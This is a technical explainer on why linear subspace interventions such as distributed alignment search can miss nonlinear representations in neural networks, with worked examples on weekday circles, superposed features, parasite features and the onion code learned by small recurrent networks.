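# Nonlinear representations that linear subspace interventions fail to find

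## What a linear subspace intervention tests and what it assumes

In a linear subspace intervention, a researcher runs a trained neural network on one input, replaces a flat slice (a linear subspace) of its internal activity with the same slice from a different input, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, use these experiments to decide whether a network represents some variable, such as the month in a question about dates or whether two objects in a list are the same. The method works well when the variable occupies a flat slice, but it can fail when the network stores and uses the variable in some other shape.

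### Activation vectors, directions and subspaces

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, the activation vector, and a language model holds one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors travel along what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The stream is a running sum: the initial encoding of the token plus whatever earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own result back through another. (A normalisation step complicates the picture slightly.)

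An activation vector can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector, from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each neuron is one coordinate axis. A direction is any line through the origin, whether or not it runs along an axis, and a linear subspace is the flat set that one or more directions span, which may be a line, a plane, or something higher-dimensional. The axes of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole stream, along with every map that reads from or writes to it, would not change what the model does. Layers can therefore pass information to each other in subspaces that don't align with any individual neuron.

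### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its modern form. In this form, each feature *i* has a direction *w*ᵢ, and the activation vector is a weighted sum, *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + …, where *x*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is present. A feature may be a very complicated function of the input, since only the map from feature values to the activation vector has to be linear.

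Elhage and colleagues had reasons to expect linear features. A neuron that matches its input against a template naturally produces a graded, linear signal. A neuron in the next layer can read a linear feature in a single step, whereas a nonlinear code would take several layers to decode. Representing features as directions may also help a network generalise beyond the cases it has seen. They knew that nonlinear codes were possible, and built one in an appendix, but their intuition was that such codes are generally inefficient.

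For some time, the hypothesis was vague about how much of a network it covers. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith thought there was considerable evidence for the weak form, but pointed out that even many examples do little to establish the strong one. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that the title should have said the strong hypothesis "is wrong".

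*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists evidence for and against the hypothesis. Researchers have found linear codes for sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and the board state in a model trained on the game Othello. Counterexamples include weekdays, numbers in addition problems, and token position in some recurrent networks. A few such counterexamples are enough to refute the strong form of the hypothesis. The weak form is harder to refute but less useful, because a linear code for one feature in one layer of one model doesn't guarantee a linear code for another feature, layer or model. An experimenter looking for a particular variable needs that variable to be linear at the layer being tested, which is a more specific claim than either form makes.

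### Why linear tools became standard

Much of the toolkit assumes the hypothesis. A probe is a small model trained to read a variable from activation vectors without changing the network; a linear probe reads along a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Steering changes the activation vector, usually by adding a direction, to push the output towards a chosen value. In the best-known case, which Lee and colleagues recount, amplifying a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write about the bridge.

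Linear probes were also attractive because they are weak. A powerful probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task itself, so its success is little evidence about the network. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on random labels, which only the probe could have learned, and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real task. They call the difference selectivity. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the opposing view, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of what information a representation contains.

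Because a linear probe is weak, its failures are hard to interpret. A failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point, which *Excess Separability* (2026) notes is weak evidence of absence. Sometimes the researcher has probed for the wrong variable. For example, linear probes on the Othello model reached only 62–75% accuracy at distinguishing black stones from white ones, but 99% at distinguishing "my" stones from "yours".

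A linear subspace intervention can fail even when the network writes every feature as a direction, because a layer may have enough dimensions to store its features but too few for linear probes to read them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the claim that features are written linearly from the claim that they can be read linearly. For a layer that stores *m* features, with at most *k* active at once, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions suffice if the decoder may be nonlinear. If the decoder must be linear, the number of dimensions required grows roughly with *k*², because each probe also picks up a little of every other active feature and these errors add up.

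Another limitation of all probes is that they show what information is present in a network, but not whether the network uses it. To find out what it uses, we have to intervene on the network.

### Swapping part of the activity

The standard intervention is the interchange intervention, which requires a hypothesis about the algorithm the network runs and two inputs, the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the part of its activity hypothesized to hold one of the algorithm's variables. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the corresponding part of its activity with the recorded part, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The swap succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would output for the base if that one variable took its value from the source.

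Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network small enough to check on paper. It takes two bits and should answer True only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers True when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It gets all four inputs right. The hypothesised algorithm keeps the two bits as two variables and combines them at the end, so a natural guess is that the first neuron holds the first bit.

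Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first bit with the source's gives the algorithm 1 and 1, so it predicts True. The network's hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Replacing the first neuron's value in the same way gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the network outputs False, so the guess fails.

Yet the network does keep the two bits apart. It has just tilted them by 20 degrees, so that the first bit lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which belongs to neither neuron. To swap along a direction, or any linear subspace, one uses

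h′ = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base).

The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Rᵀh gives a vector's coordinates along them, the subtraction gives the difference between the source's and base's coordinates, and the outer R converts that difference back into a vector to add to the base. The part of the base perpendicular to the subspace doesn't change. In the example, R has the single column (0.94, 0.34). The source's coordinate along it is 1 and the base's is 0, so h′ = (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). The entries of h′ sum to 1.88, and the network answers True, as predicted.

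Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that come out as the algorithm predicts. Four possible bases and four possible sources make sixteen pairs. The tilted swap succeeds on all sixteen, so its IIA is 100%. The neuron swap fails only on the pair above, so its IIA is 15/16 (about 94%). A wrong hypothesis can score this high partly because the algorithm predicts False for twelve of the sixteen pairs, so even a network that always answered False would score 75%. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score that a useless swap would get.

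### Letting gradient descent find the subspace

In a real network, nobody knows the tilt in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds it by training. The researcher chooses a layer, a position and a number of dimensions *k*, and uses the algorithm to label a large set of base–source pairs with predicted outputs. Gradient descent then adjusts only the rotation R, leaving the network's weights frozen, to minimise the cross-entropy between the network's output after the swap and the predicted output. This loss falls as the network puts more probability on the predicted answer.

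In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) use DAS on date questions with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. If the base question is which month comes two months after April, and the source question is which month comes six months after October, replacing the base's month variable with the source's should change the answer from June to December. For questions about months, they tried every *k* from 1 to 8 and kept the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) modifies the original DAS to learn the number of dimensions along with the rotation.

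The first large test of DAS used a task called hierarchical equality, in which a network receives two pairs of objects and must output whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. The obvious algorithm computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the two truth values. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found subspaces for both truth values with an IIA of 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. A researcher who searched only groups of neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network does not compute the two equalities.

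### From swaps to algorithms

The theory of causal abstraction justifies the step from successful swaps to "the network implements this algorithm". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, systems in which one can set a variable and observe the effects. An alignment pairs each variable of the algorithm with some part of the network and translates the network's states into the algorithm's. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. IIA is a graded version of this condition, for networks that satisfy it only most of the time.

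The interventions matter because they can distinguish between algorithms that solve a task equally well. For hierarchical equality, another algorithm stores the identity of the first object and computes the answer in the final step. On ordinary inputs, it gives the same outputs as the two-equalities algorithm. Under DAS, its IIA stayed near 50% in most settings.

The theory does not require the alignment to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit with an alignment map, an invertible function that turns an activation vector into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The intervention applies the map, swaps the chosen coordinates, and applies the inverse. If the map leaves the vector unchanged, the intervention swaps neurons; if the map is a rotation, the intervention is DAS. The map can also be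 a neural network. Geiger and colleagues had noted in their DAS paper that the method would still make sense with nonlinear maps but would be harder to implement efficiently. The restriction to linear subspaces therefore rests partly on the linear representation hypothesis and partly on convenience.

### Missing a variable and inventing one

Because DAS searches only flat subspaces, it can produce a false negative, missing a variable that the network encodes and uses. For instance, some recurrent networks store several items in the same directions and distinguish them by scale. Swapping a subspace cannot separate the items in this "onion" code. The experimenter cannot tell from a low IIA alone what caused it. The variable may be absent, sit at another layer, or need more dimensions than *k* allows. The training may also have got stuck, or the code may not be flat.

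Allowing any invertible map would deal with the last of these, but it risks a false positive, where the test reports a variable that the network does not encode or use in that way. This risk is severe, because Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map will align any network with any algorithm for its task. The map can compute the variable itself, and the result can then be wrongly attributed to the network, a problem researchers have long debated with powerful probes.

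Interventions that use a learned rotation can also mislead. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained, random networks, IIA stayed at chance for small networks but rose above it once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They also tested BERT, an older language model, on whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A subspace for the entailment relation reached 100% IIA. A second rotation then split off a part of that subspace that held the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 98%, so the apparent representation of entailment was made up of separate representations of the two words.

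## Theory: which encodings a subspace swap can and cannot find

A subspace swap works on some of the counterexamples that Lee and colleagues list and fails on others, because they are nonlinear in unrelated ways. Weekdays lie on a circle, but the circle sits in a plane, so swapping the whole plane replaces one day with another exactly. No subspace can separate the items in the onion code of some recurrent networks. A variable can also look nonlinear because it is a joint function of values the network stores, such as their product. A swap fails there too, but it is debatable whether the network represents the variable at that point.

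### A curve in a subspace of its own

Suppose a network represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a unit circle, 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at 0 degrees and Thursday at 154.3. Monday's coordinates are then (1, 0) and Thursday's are (−0.90, 0.43). Let Monday be the base and Thursday the source. Swapping both coordinates gives Thursday's point. Swapping only the first gives (−0.90, 0), which is midway between Thursday and Friday, since Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43).

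The full swap works because it copies all of the source's coordinates in the subspace instead of moving along the curve, so it would work equally well for a helix or seven scattered points. The subspace must be large enough to contain the whole curve, and other variables must stay out of it. Suppose the activation vector is *c*(*v*) + *g*, where *c*(*v*) lies in the subspace and *g* holds everything else and is perpendicular to the subspace. The swap then gives *c*(*v*_source) + *g*_base, which is the vector the network would have produced if only that one variable had changed.

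A subspace that is too small can still score above chance. If later layers pick the day closest in angle, swapping only the first coordinate gives the right day for 21 of the 49 base–source pairs, or 43%, compared with 14% for guessing. (Two pairs are ties, including Monday to Thursday.) An experimenter who tried only *k* = 1 might therefore report weak evidence for a weekday variable that the network encodes perfectly in two dimensions.

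Adding a fixed vector, a different linear method, does fail on circles. The vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). If it meant "three days later", adding it to Tuesday would give Friday, but the result is (−1.28, 1.22), which is closest in angle to Thursday. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) cites circles as features that linear interventions cannot manipulate. That is true of the additive interventions it sets out to generalise, but not of a swap of the plane.

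### Irreducible features, and whether a circle is linear

The weekday circle comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, who found such circles in language models. They wanted a test for whether a feature with several dimensions is really one thing or just a bundle of simpler features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, *a* and *b*, that meet either of these conditions:

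- The parts are statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The distribution is a mixture of pieces that never overlap, and in one of them *b* is always zero. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own axis and only one is active at a time.

A feature that allows neither split is irreducible. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also measure how nearly a feature meets each one. Their separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two parts under any rotation. Their mixture index is the largest share of active points that any projection puts in a narrow band around zero. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. The weekday circle fits this pattern because, under any rotation, knowing one coordinate leaves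 at most two possible values for the other, and no straight line passes through more than two of the seven days.

The definition of an irreducible feature matters for a swap mainly when the experimenter replaces only part of a feature. If latitude and longitude are independent, swapping latitude alone gives another possible place. Swapping part of an irreducible feature can give a point like (−0.90, 0), which no input produces. Swapping part of a reducible feature can also go wrong. For example, swapping only the poodle axis from a poodle into a beagle gives both breeds at once. The definition describes only how activation vectors are distributed over some set of inputs, not what later layers do with them.

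The paper's first title, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, started an argument about terminology. In a footnote to the later version, Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The circles are nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the paper's definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thought mathematical linearity mattered much more. It means that a network represents two features together by adding their vectors, and represents a feature more intensely by making its vector longer. A circular representation can meet both conditions if changing the angle changes the meaning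 and changing the length changes only the intensity. Olah thought most interpretability work could then continue with little change, whereas a failure of mathematical linearity would send the field "back to the drawing board". He was not at all confident that his definitions would last.

He also raised a complication for choosing *k*. The vectors for nearby points on a curve are nearly parallel, so a network that needs to tell them apart may bend the curve through extra dimensions. Apparent noise around a clean circle may then be part of the code, and the subspace the network uses may be larger than the plane in which a researcher sees the circle.

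### Several variables on one direction

Length can also encode something other than intensity. Suppose a network stores two digits, *p* and *q*, in a single number, *h* = *p* + 0.1*q*, so that 3 and 7 become 3.7. If the base is 3.7 and the source is 5.2, replacing only the first digit should give 5.7. But the only subspaces of a line are the whole line and the origin, so a swap can only give 5.2 or leave 3.7 unchanged. More training or a larger *k* won't help. If a nonlinear map first splits each number into its whole part and its remainder, swapping the whole part gives 5.7.

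If later layers need the digits separately, a subspace swap on this code always gives a false negative. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) reports that small recurrent networks learn a version of this code with many dimensions, called the onion representation.

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear writing from linear reading. Writing is linear if the activation vector is *Az*, where *z* lists the feature values and each column of *A* is the vector along which the network writes one feature. Reading is linear if some matrix *B* recovers the values, so that *BᵀAz* ≈ *z*. In the digit code, writing is linear because *h* is a weighted sum of *p* and *q*, with *A* = (1, 0.1). But no linear probe can read *q*, because any nonzero multiple of *h* responds ten times as strongly to *p* as to *q*.

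Some definitions of the hypothesis cover only the writing half. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines it as the claim that a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. The weekday circle meets this definition, and so does the digit code if "the second digit is 7" counts as a concept with the vector 0.7. An experimenter therefore can't use a definition that covers only writing to predict whether a swap will work.

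### Writing along one direction and reading along another

A network may write a feature along one direction and read it along another, even when both operations are linear. Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's writing vector and reading vector can be almost perpendicular, and that the writing vectors of different features can almost coincide. Linear reading only requires each reading vector to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' writing vectors. But the swap formula in the previous section uses the same directions to read the source's value and to write it into the base.

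Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy". To see how it affects a swap, suppose the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). It can then read "cat" from an activation vector (*x*, *y*) as *x* − 0.75*y* and "happy" as 1.25*y*, with no interference. Let the base be a happy text without cats, with activation (0.6, 0.8), and the source an unhappy text about a cat, with activation (1, 0). Replacing the cat variable should give (1.6, 0.8), which reads as 1 for both features.

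- Swapping along the writing direction of "cat" gives (1, 0.8). "Happy" is still 1, but "cat" reaches only 0.4.
- Swapping along its reading direction gives (1.24, 0.32). "Cat" is now 1, but "happy" has dropped to 0.4.
- Swapping along a direction between them, 20 degrees from the writing direction, gives 0.78 for "cat" and 0.72 for "happy".

The compromise is good enough if later layers only check whether each value exceeds a half. But for two features and that threshold, it exists only when the writing directions are more than 45 degrees apart. A network may benefit from placing them closer together. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) notes that features that tend to occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can occupy similar directions, and that the overlap then helps decoding. Overlap also does less damage on average than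 in the worst case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the *k*² bound in the previous section assumes one fixed linear reader that must work for every combination of active features, and that average accuracy can behave differently.

One remedy is to replace the rotation in DAS with any invertible linear map. Such a map can read along one direction and write along another, and it gives (1.6, 0.8) exactly. But it can also join unrelated directions, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows with a thought experiment. The experiment starts with a language model that has a direction controlling whether the next verb is singular or plural. It then adds one neuron that records the gender of the subject but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

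Let −1 stand for masculine and for singular, and +1 for feminine and for plural. The base sentence is about a man and the source sentence is about a woman, both singular. A linear map can read the gender neuron and add the difference of 2 to both that neuron and the verb direction. This moves the verb coordinate from −1 to +1, so the model outputs "are" instead of "is". The swap makes it look as if gender controls the number of the verb. A rotation can transfer at most half of the difference, which would leave the verb coordinate here at 0, on the boundary between singular and plural. A stronger gender signal would move it past the boundary.

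Sutter and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. DAS found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The diagnosis depends on whether two directions in a network "operate independently", which Sutter and colleagues acknowledge is hard to define. Still, a successful swap is not sufficient evidence for a variable, even when the map is linear.

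### A variable that is a product of stored values

Suppose a layer holds *h* = (*a*, *b*), where each entry is +1 or −1, and the network later outputs both *a* and the product *ab*. An experimenter hypothesises an algorithm with two variables, *a* and *p* = *ab*, and tests for *p*. After a successful swap, the network should output the source's product and the base's *a*. The table shows what happens when the base is (1, 1).

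| Source (*a*, *b*) | Predicted output (*ab*, *a*) | Output after swapping *b* | Output after the nonlinear swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1), wrong | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1), wrong | (1, 1) |

Swapping *b* works only when the base and the source have the same *a*, which is true of 8 of the 16 possible pairs. Tilting the direction helps a little. If later layers use the signs of the two entries, the best direction gets 10 of the 16 pairs right.

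The nonlinear swap uses the map (*a*, *b*) → (*a*, *ab*), which is its own inverse because *a*² = 1. Replacing the base's second coordinate with the source's gives (*a*_base, *p*_source). Mapping back gives (*a*_base, *a*_base · *p*_source), and the product of these entries is *p*_source for all sixteen pairs of base and source.

It is simpler to say that the network stores *a* and *b* on separate axes, and a later layer multiplies them, than to say that the network represents *p* nonlinearly and the linear method missed it. If the experimenter tests for *b* instead of *p*, swapping the second coordinate succeeds on all sixteen pairs. On this reading, the linear method correctly fails to find *p*, because the layer doesn't yet hold the product, and the nonlinear swap is a false positive. In the third row of the table, the source's *b* is +1, yet the nonlinear swap puts −1 into the network.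 The swap produced that value by doing the multiplication itself, which is the danger that Sutter and colleagues identified in unrestricted alignment maps.

Measurements at this layer alone cannot settle the question, because (*a*, *b*) and (*a*, *ab*) carry the same information, but evidence from other layers can help. If a linear swap for *p* fails here but succeeds one layer later, the network most likely computes the product in between. The digit code is less open to this dispute because it already stores the digits themselves. The only computation left is to separate them, yet no subspace isolates either digit.

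Linear probes decode the colour of a stone poorly in the Othello model. This colour is a real example of a product, because it depends jointly on whether the stone belongs to the player about to move and on which colour that player has.

### What the hypothesis is supposed to claim

To make the hypothesis falsifiable, Lee and colleagues state it for a single model, layer, feature and dataset. A feature is linearly represented there if some linear map recovers it from the activation vectors to within a stated error. Because this definition requires a linear readout, the digit code fails it. The weekday circle passes if the task is to name the day, because when each day has a readout pointing towards it, the correct day always gets the highest score. Yet the same survey lists weekdays as a counterexample.

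Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers have used the hypothesis's name for at least four claims rather than a single one: that a relation is a constant difference between activation vectors, that a probe can read a feature, that activation vectors are sums of feature vectors, and that a feature occupies a subspace. Yao and colleagues think each claim should come with a mathematical group, the set of coordinate changes that don't count as real differences between representations.

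The claims we can make about a representation depend on which group of transformations we treat as harmless. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so if only rotations are harmless, we can say that the weekdays form a circle. A general invertible linear map can turn the circle into an ellipse, but it still maps a plane to a plane. The claim that the weekdays lie in a plane therefore holds under a larger group and is the stronger claim about the network.

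The argument also explains why a probe and a steering vector are different objects, even though software stores both as lists of the same length. If one axis of the activation space is stretched tenfold, a displacement along it becomes ten times longer, but the probe weight that gives the same reading becomes ten times smaller. To treat one as the other, a researcher must assume a particular way of measuring lengths and angles. A rotation-based swap makes the same assumption, because it leaves the component perpendicular to the subspace unchanged.

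At some points in a transformer, the assumption has no basis in what the model computes. An attention head uses the dot product of a query vector and a key vector to determine how much one token attends to another. Applying any invertible linear map to the queries and a compensating map to the keys leaves every dot product unchanged. This can change the angles between queries without changing the function the model computes, so DAS on query vectors could give different results for two models that behave identically.

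Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so its geometry is a fact about the model we have. But they argue that anyone who wants to generalise from that geometry must show that it is stable across training runs. Their framework makes claims comparable, but it doesn't predict which codes a network will learn.

### Why transformers might favour linear codes

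*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture forces linear codes. Attention moves information between tokens through a linear map, and the unembedding, also a linear map, turns the last activation vector into scores for the next token. If such a map reads a feature from an activation vector *h*, some direction *w* exists for which *w* · *h* depends only on the feature's value. The activation vectors of two contexts with the same feature value may differ in any direction perpendicular to *w*, but must have the same component along *w*. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the feature occupies the same subspace in every context.

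The theorem applies only to features that a linear map can decode, so it assumes much of what is in dispute. The direction it gives is for reading a feature, and in the cat example a swap along that direction damaged another feature. In an appendix, Saurez and colleagues also misstate how many dimensions a linear readout needs. They say it can separate several values only if no value's point lies in the affine span of the others, but seven weekdays on a circle in a plane violate that condition, and a linear readout still separates them.

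The experiment by Saurez and colleagues is more informative. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the linear unembedding with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activation vectors reached about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. So a linear readout seems to push a model towards linear codes, and a nonlinear readout allows others. But ordinary transformers contain nonlinear blocks in every layer, and that pressure does not apply to a feature that only those blocks read. Saurez and colleagues themselves exclude features that act through queries and keys.

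Other explanations start from training. Lee and colleagues point out that existing proofs derive linear codes from training on next-token prediction only for the final layer. Experiments usually find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers, and nobody has explained the mismatch. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved exactly how concept directions line up during training, but only for a minimal linear network. In nonlinear networks, the outcome depended on the activation function. With ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero, it depended less on the structure of the targets and more on that of the inputs.

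*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports the result most favourable to subspace swaps. Small transformers trained on sequences designed to test whether they would separate the underlying factors gave those factors separate subspaces of several dimensions each. The theory correctly predicted how many dimensions they would use, and recurrent networks did the same. The points within each subspace formed intricate patterns, but swapping the whole subspace copies any pattern intact. The paper suggests that larger models may factor their activations in the same way, though its experiments cover only small ones.

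## Controlled experiment: recurrent networks that store position as magnitude

Small recurrent networks don't always keep separate factors in separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat a list of symbols, and the smallest ones learned the onion code, which uses magnitude to mark each symbol's place in the list. Subspace swaps almost completely failed on these networks. The networks must still store which symbol was in each position, because they could not repeat the list otherwise.

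### The repeat task

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a single vector, the hidden state, after each token. In the repeat task, it reads between one and nine tokens drawn at random from 30 symbols, with repeats allowed. After a marker, it must output the same tokens in the same order. It cannot look back at the input, so at the end of the list its hidden state must contain everything it needs. Csordás and colleagues intervened at that point.

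They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network. At each step, a GRU computes a candidate vector *u* from the new token and the old state, then mixes it with the old state:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors channel by channel, where a channel is one number in the state. The gate *z* holds a value between 0 and 1 for each channel. A value near 0 leaves the channel almost unchanged, and a value near 1 overwrites it. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs over the better-known LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) because a GRU has one state vector and an LSTM has two.

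In the second phase, the network receives each token it outputs as its next input. The onion code depends on this feedback.

The researchers trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 hidden units, on a million sequences. When tested on 5,000 new sequences, the 48-unit networks repeated 95% exactly and the 64-unit networks 97%. The larger networks made almost no errors.

### Two linear hypotheses

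The first hypothesis was that the hidden state has one linear subspace for each position in the list. Csordás and colleagues tested it with a variant of DAS that also learns to assign each rotated dimension to one position or to none. This lets the subspaces differ in size, which makes sense because every list has a first token but few have a ninth.

Each test swapped a random set of positions. For example, if the base is *q d m c*, the source is *f r a k*, and the swap replaces positions one and three, the network should output *f d a c*. The swaps worked in networks with 512 or more units and mostly failed in smaller ones.

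The second hypothesis was that the state stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, or bigrams. Bigrams are useful with feedback because, after outputting *d*, a network could find the stored pair that begins with *d* and output its second token. Lists with repeated tokens need another mechanism. Each token except the first and last belongs to two pairs, so Csordás and colleagues changed one token at a time by replacing both of its pairs with pairs from sources that had the same neighbouring tokens. Bigram swaps worked in networks with 256 units and about half the time with 128, but not with 48 or 64.

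The table gives the mean accuracy over five runs. Its last row is the intervention for the third hypothesis, the onion code.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Single-token subspace swap | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Bigram subspace swap | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
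| Onion edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The single-token test is harsher than the other two because it often replaces several positions at once, and one wrong token anywhere makes the whole list count as a failure. The bigram swap is a fairer comparison for the onion edit because both change one token at a time. It also tests the first hypothesis, since it copies everything a single-token swap would copy, plus the neighbours.

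### What the gates suggested

To find out how the smallest networks solved the task, Csordás and colleagues looked at their gates. In a 1,024-unit network, the gates closed abruptly and at different times. A channel whose gate has closed keeps its contents, so different tokens ended up in different channels, as the first hypothesis predicts.

In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered every channel in a smaller proportion than the one before it. This suggested that the size of a token's contribution could mark its position.

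### The toy model by hand

Csordás and colleagues built a toy model to show how such a code can work. It adds each token's embedding (the vector that stands for that token) to the state, multiplied by a scale that starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor γ = 0.4 at every step. Suppose the symbols *a*, *b* and *c* have embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The list *b a b* then gives

h = 1*b* + 0.4*a* + 0.16*b* = (0.4, 1.16, 0).

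The model reads the list back by repeatedly outputting the symbol with the largest entry:

1. The largest entry is 1.16, so the model outputs *b*. The scale has been reset to −1, so when *b* comes back as input, the model subtracts it once and leaves (0.4, 0.16, 0).
2. The largest entry is now 0.4, so the model outputs *a*. The scale is now −0.4, and subtracting 0.4*a* leaves (0, 0.16, 0).
3. The model outputs *b*, subtracts 0.16*b*, and the state is empty.

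Each output removes the outer layer and exposes the next, which is why Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

To change the second token from *a* to *c*, we can add 0.4(*c* − *a*) to the original state. This gives (0, 1.16, 0.4), which the model decodes as *b c b*.

A subspace swap cannot make the same change. If the source is *a c a*, its state is (1.16, 0, 0.4). Copying the third coordinate into the base adds the *c* but leaves the old *a*, so both coordinates are 0.4. Copying the first coordinate as well removes the old *a*, but replaces it with the 1.16 from the source's first and third tokens. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because the directions that distinguish *a* from *c* are the same at every position.

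The model can handle lists of any length only if γ is below 0.5. The first token contributes 1 to its symbol's entry. In the worst case, all the later tokens are copies of one other symbol, whose entry γ + γ² + γ³ + … approaches γ/(1 − γ) as the list grows. This limit is below 1 only when γ is below 0.5. With γ = 0.4, the later tokens always add up to less than 0.67. With γ = 0.6, the list *a b b b* gives *a* an entry of 1 and *b* an entry of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176, so the model wrongly outputs *b* first. After each correct subtraction, the same argument applies to the rest of the list, with every scale multiplied by γ.

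Numerical precision also limits the code. The ninth token has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007, while the 16-bit number format that Csordás and colleagues used has steps of about 0.008 just above 1. They found that GRUs still learned onion codes easily in this format, and they suggest that a network may spread the code redundantly over many channels.

### Editing a trained network

A trained GRU has no known γ or embeddings, so the onion edit learns them. For position *j*, the scale and the edit are

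s = gγ^j + βj + b

h′ = h + s ⊙ (new embedding − old embedding).

The exponential term is the decay from the toy model, and the other two terms allow a linear drift and an offset. Each of *g*, γ, β and *b* has a separate value for every channel. The edit also learns an embedding for each of the 30 symbols, separate from the network's input embeddings. Csordás and colleagues trained the edit the same way as DAS.

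At 64 units, the onion edit succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 1% for the bigram swap. Greater flexibility does not explain the gap, because the onion edit has about as many trainable parameters (30 × 64 + 4 × 64 = 2,176) as a rotation of a 64-dimensional space has degrees of freedom (64 × 63/2 = 2,016), and the DAS variant also learns an assignment of dimensions.

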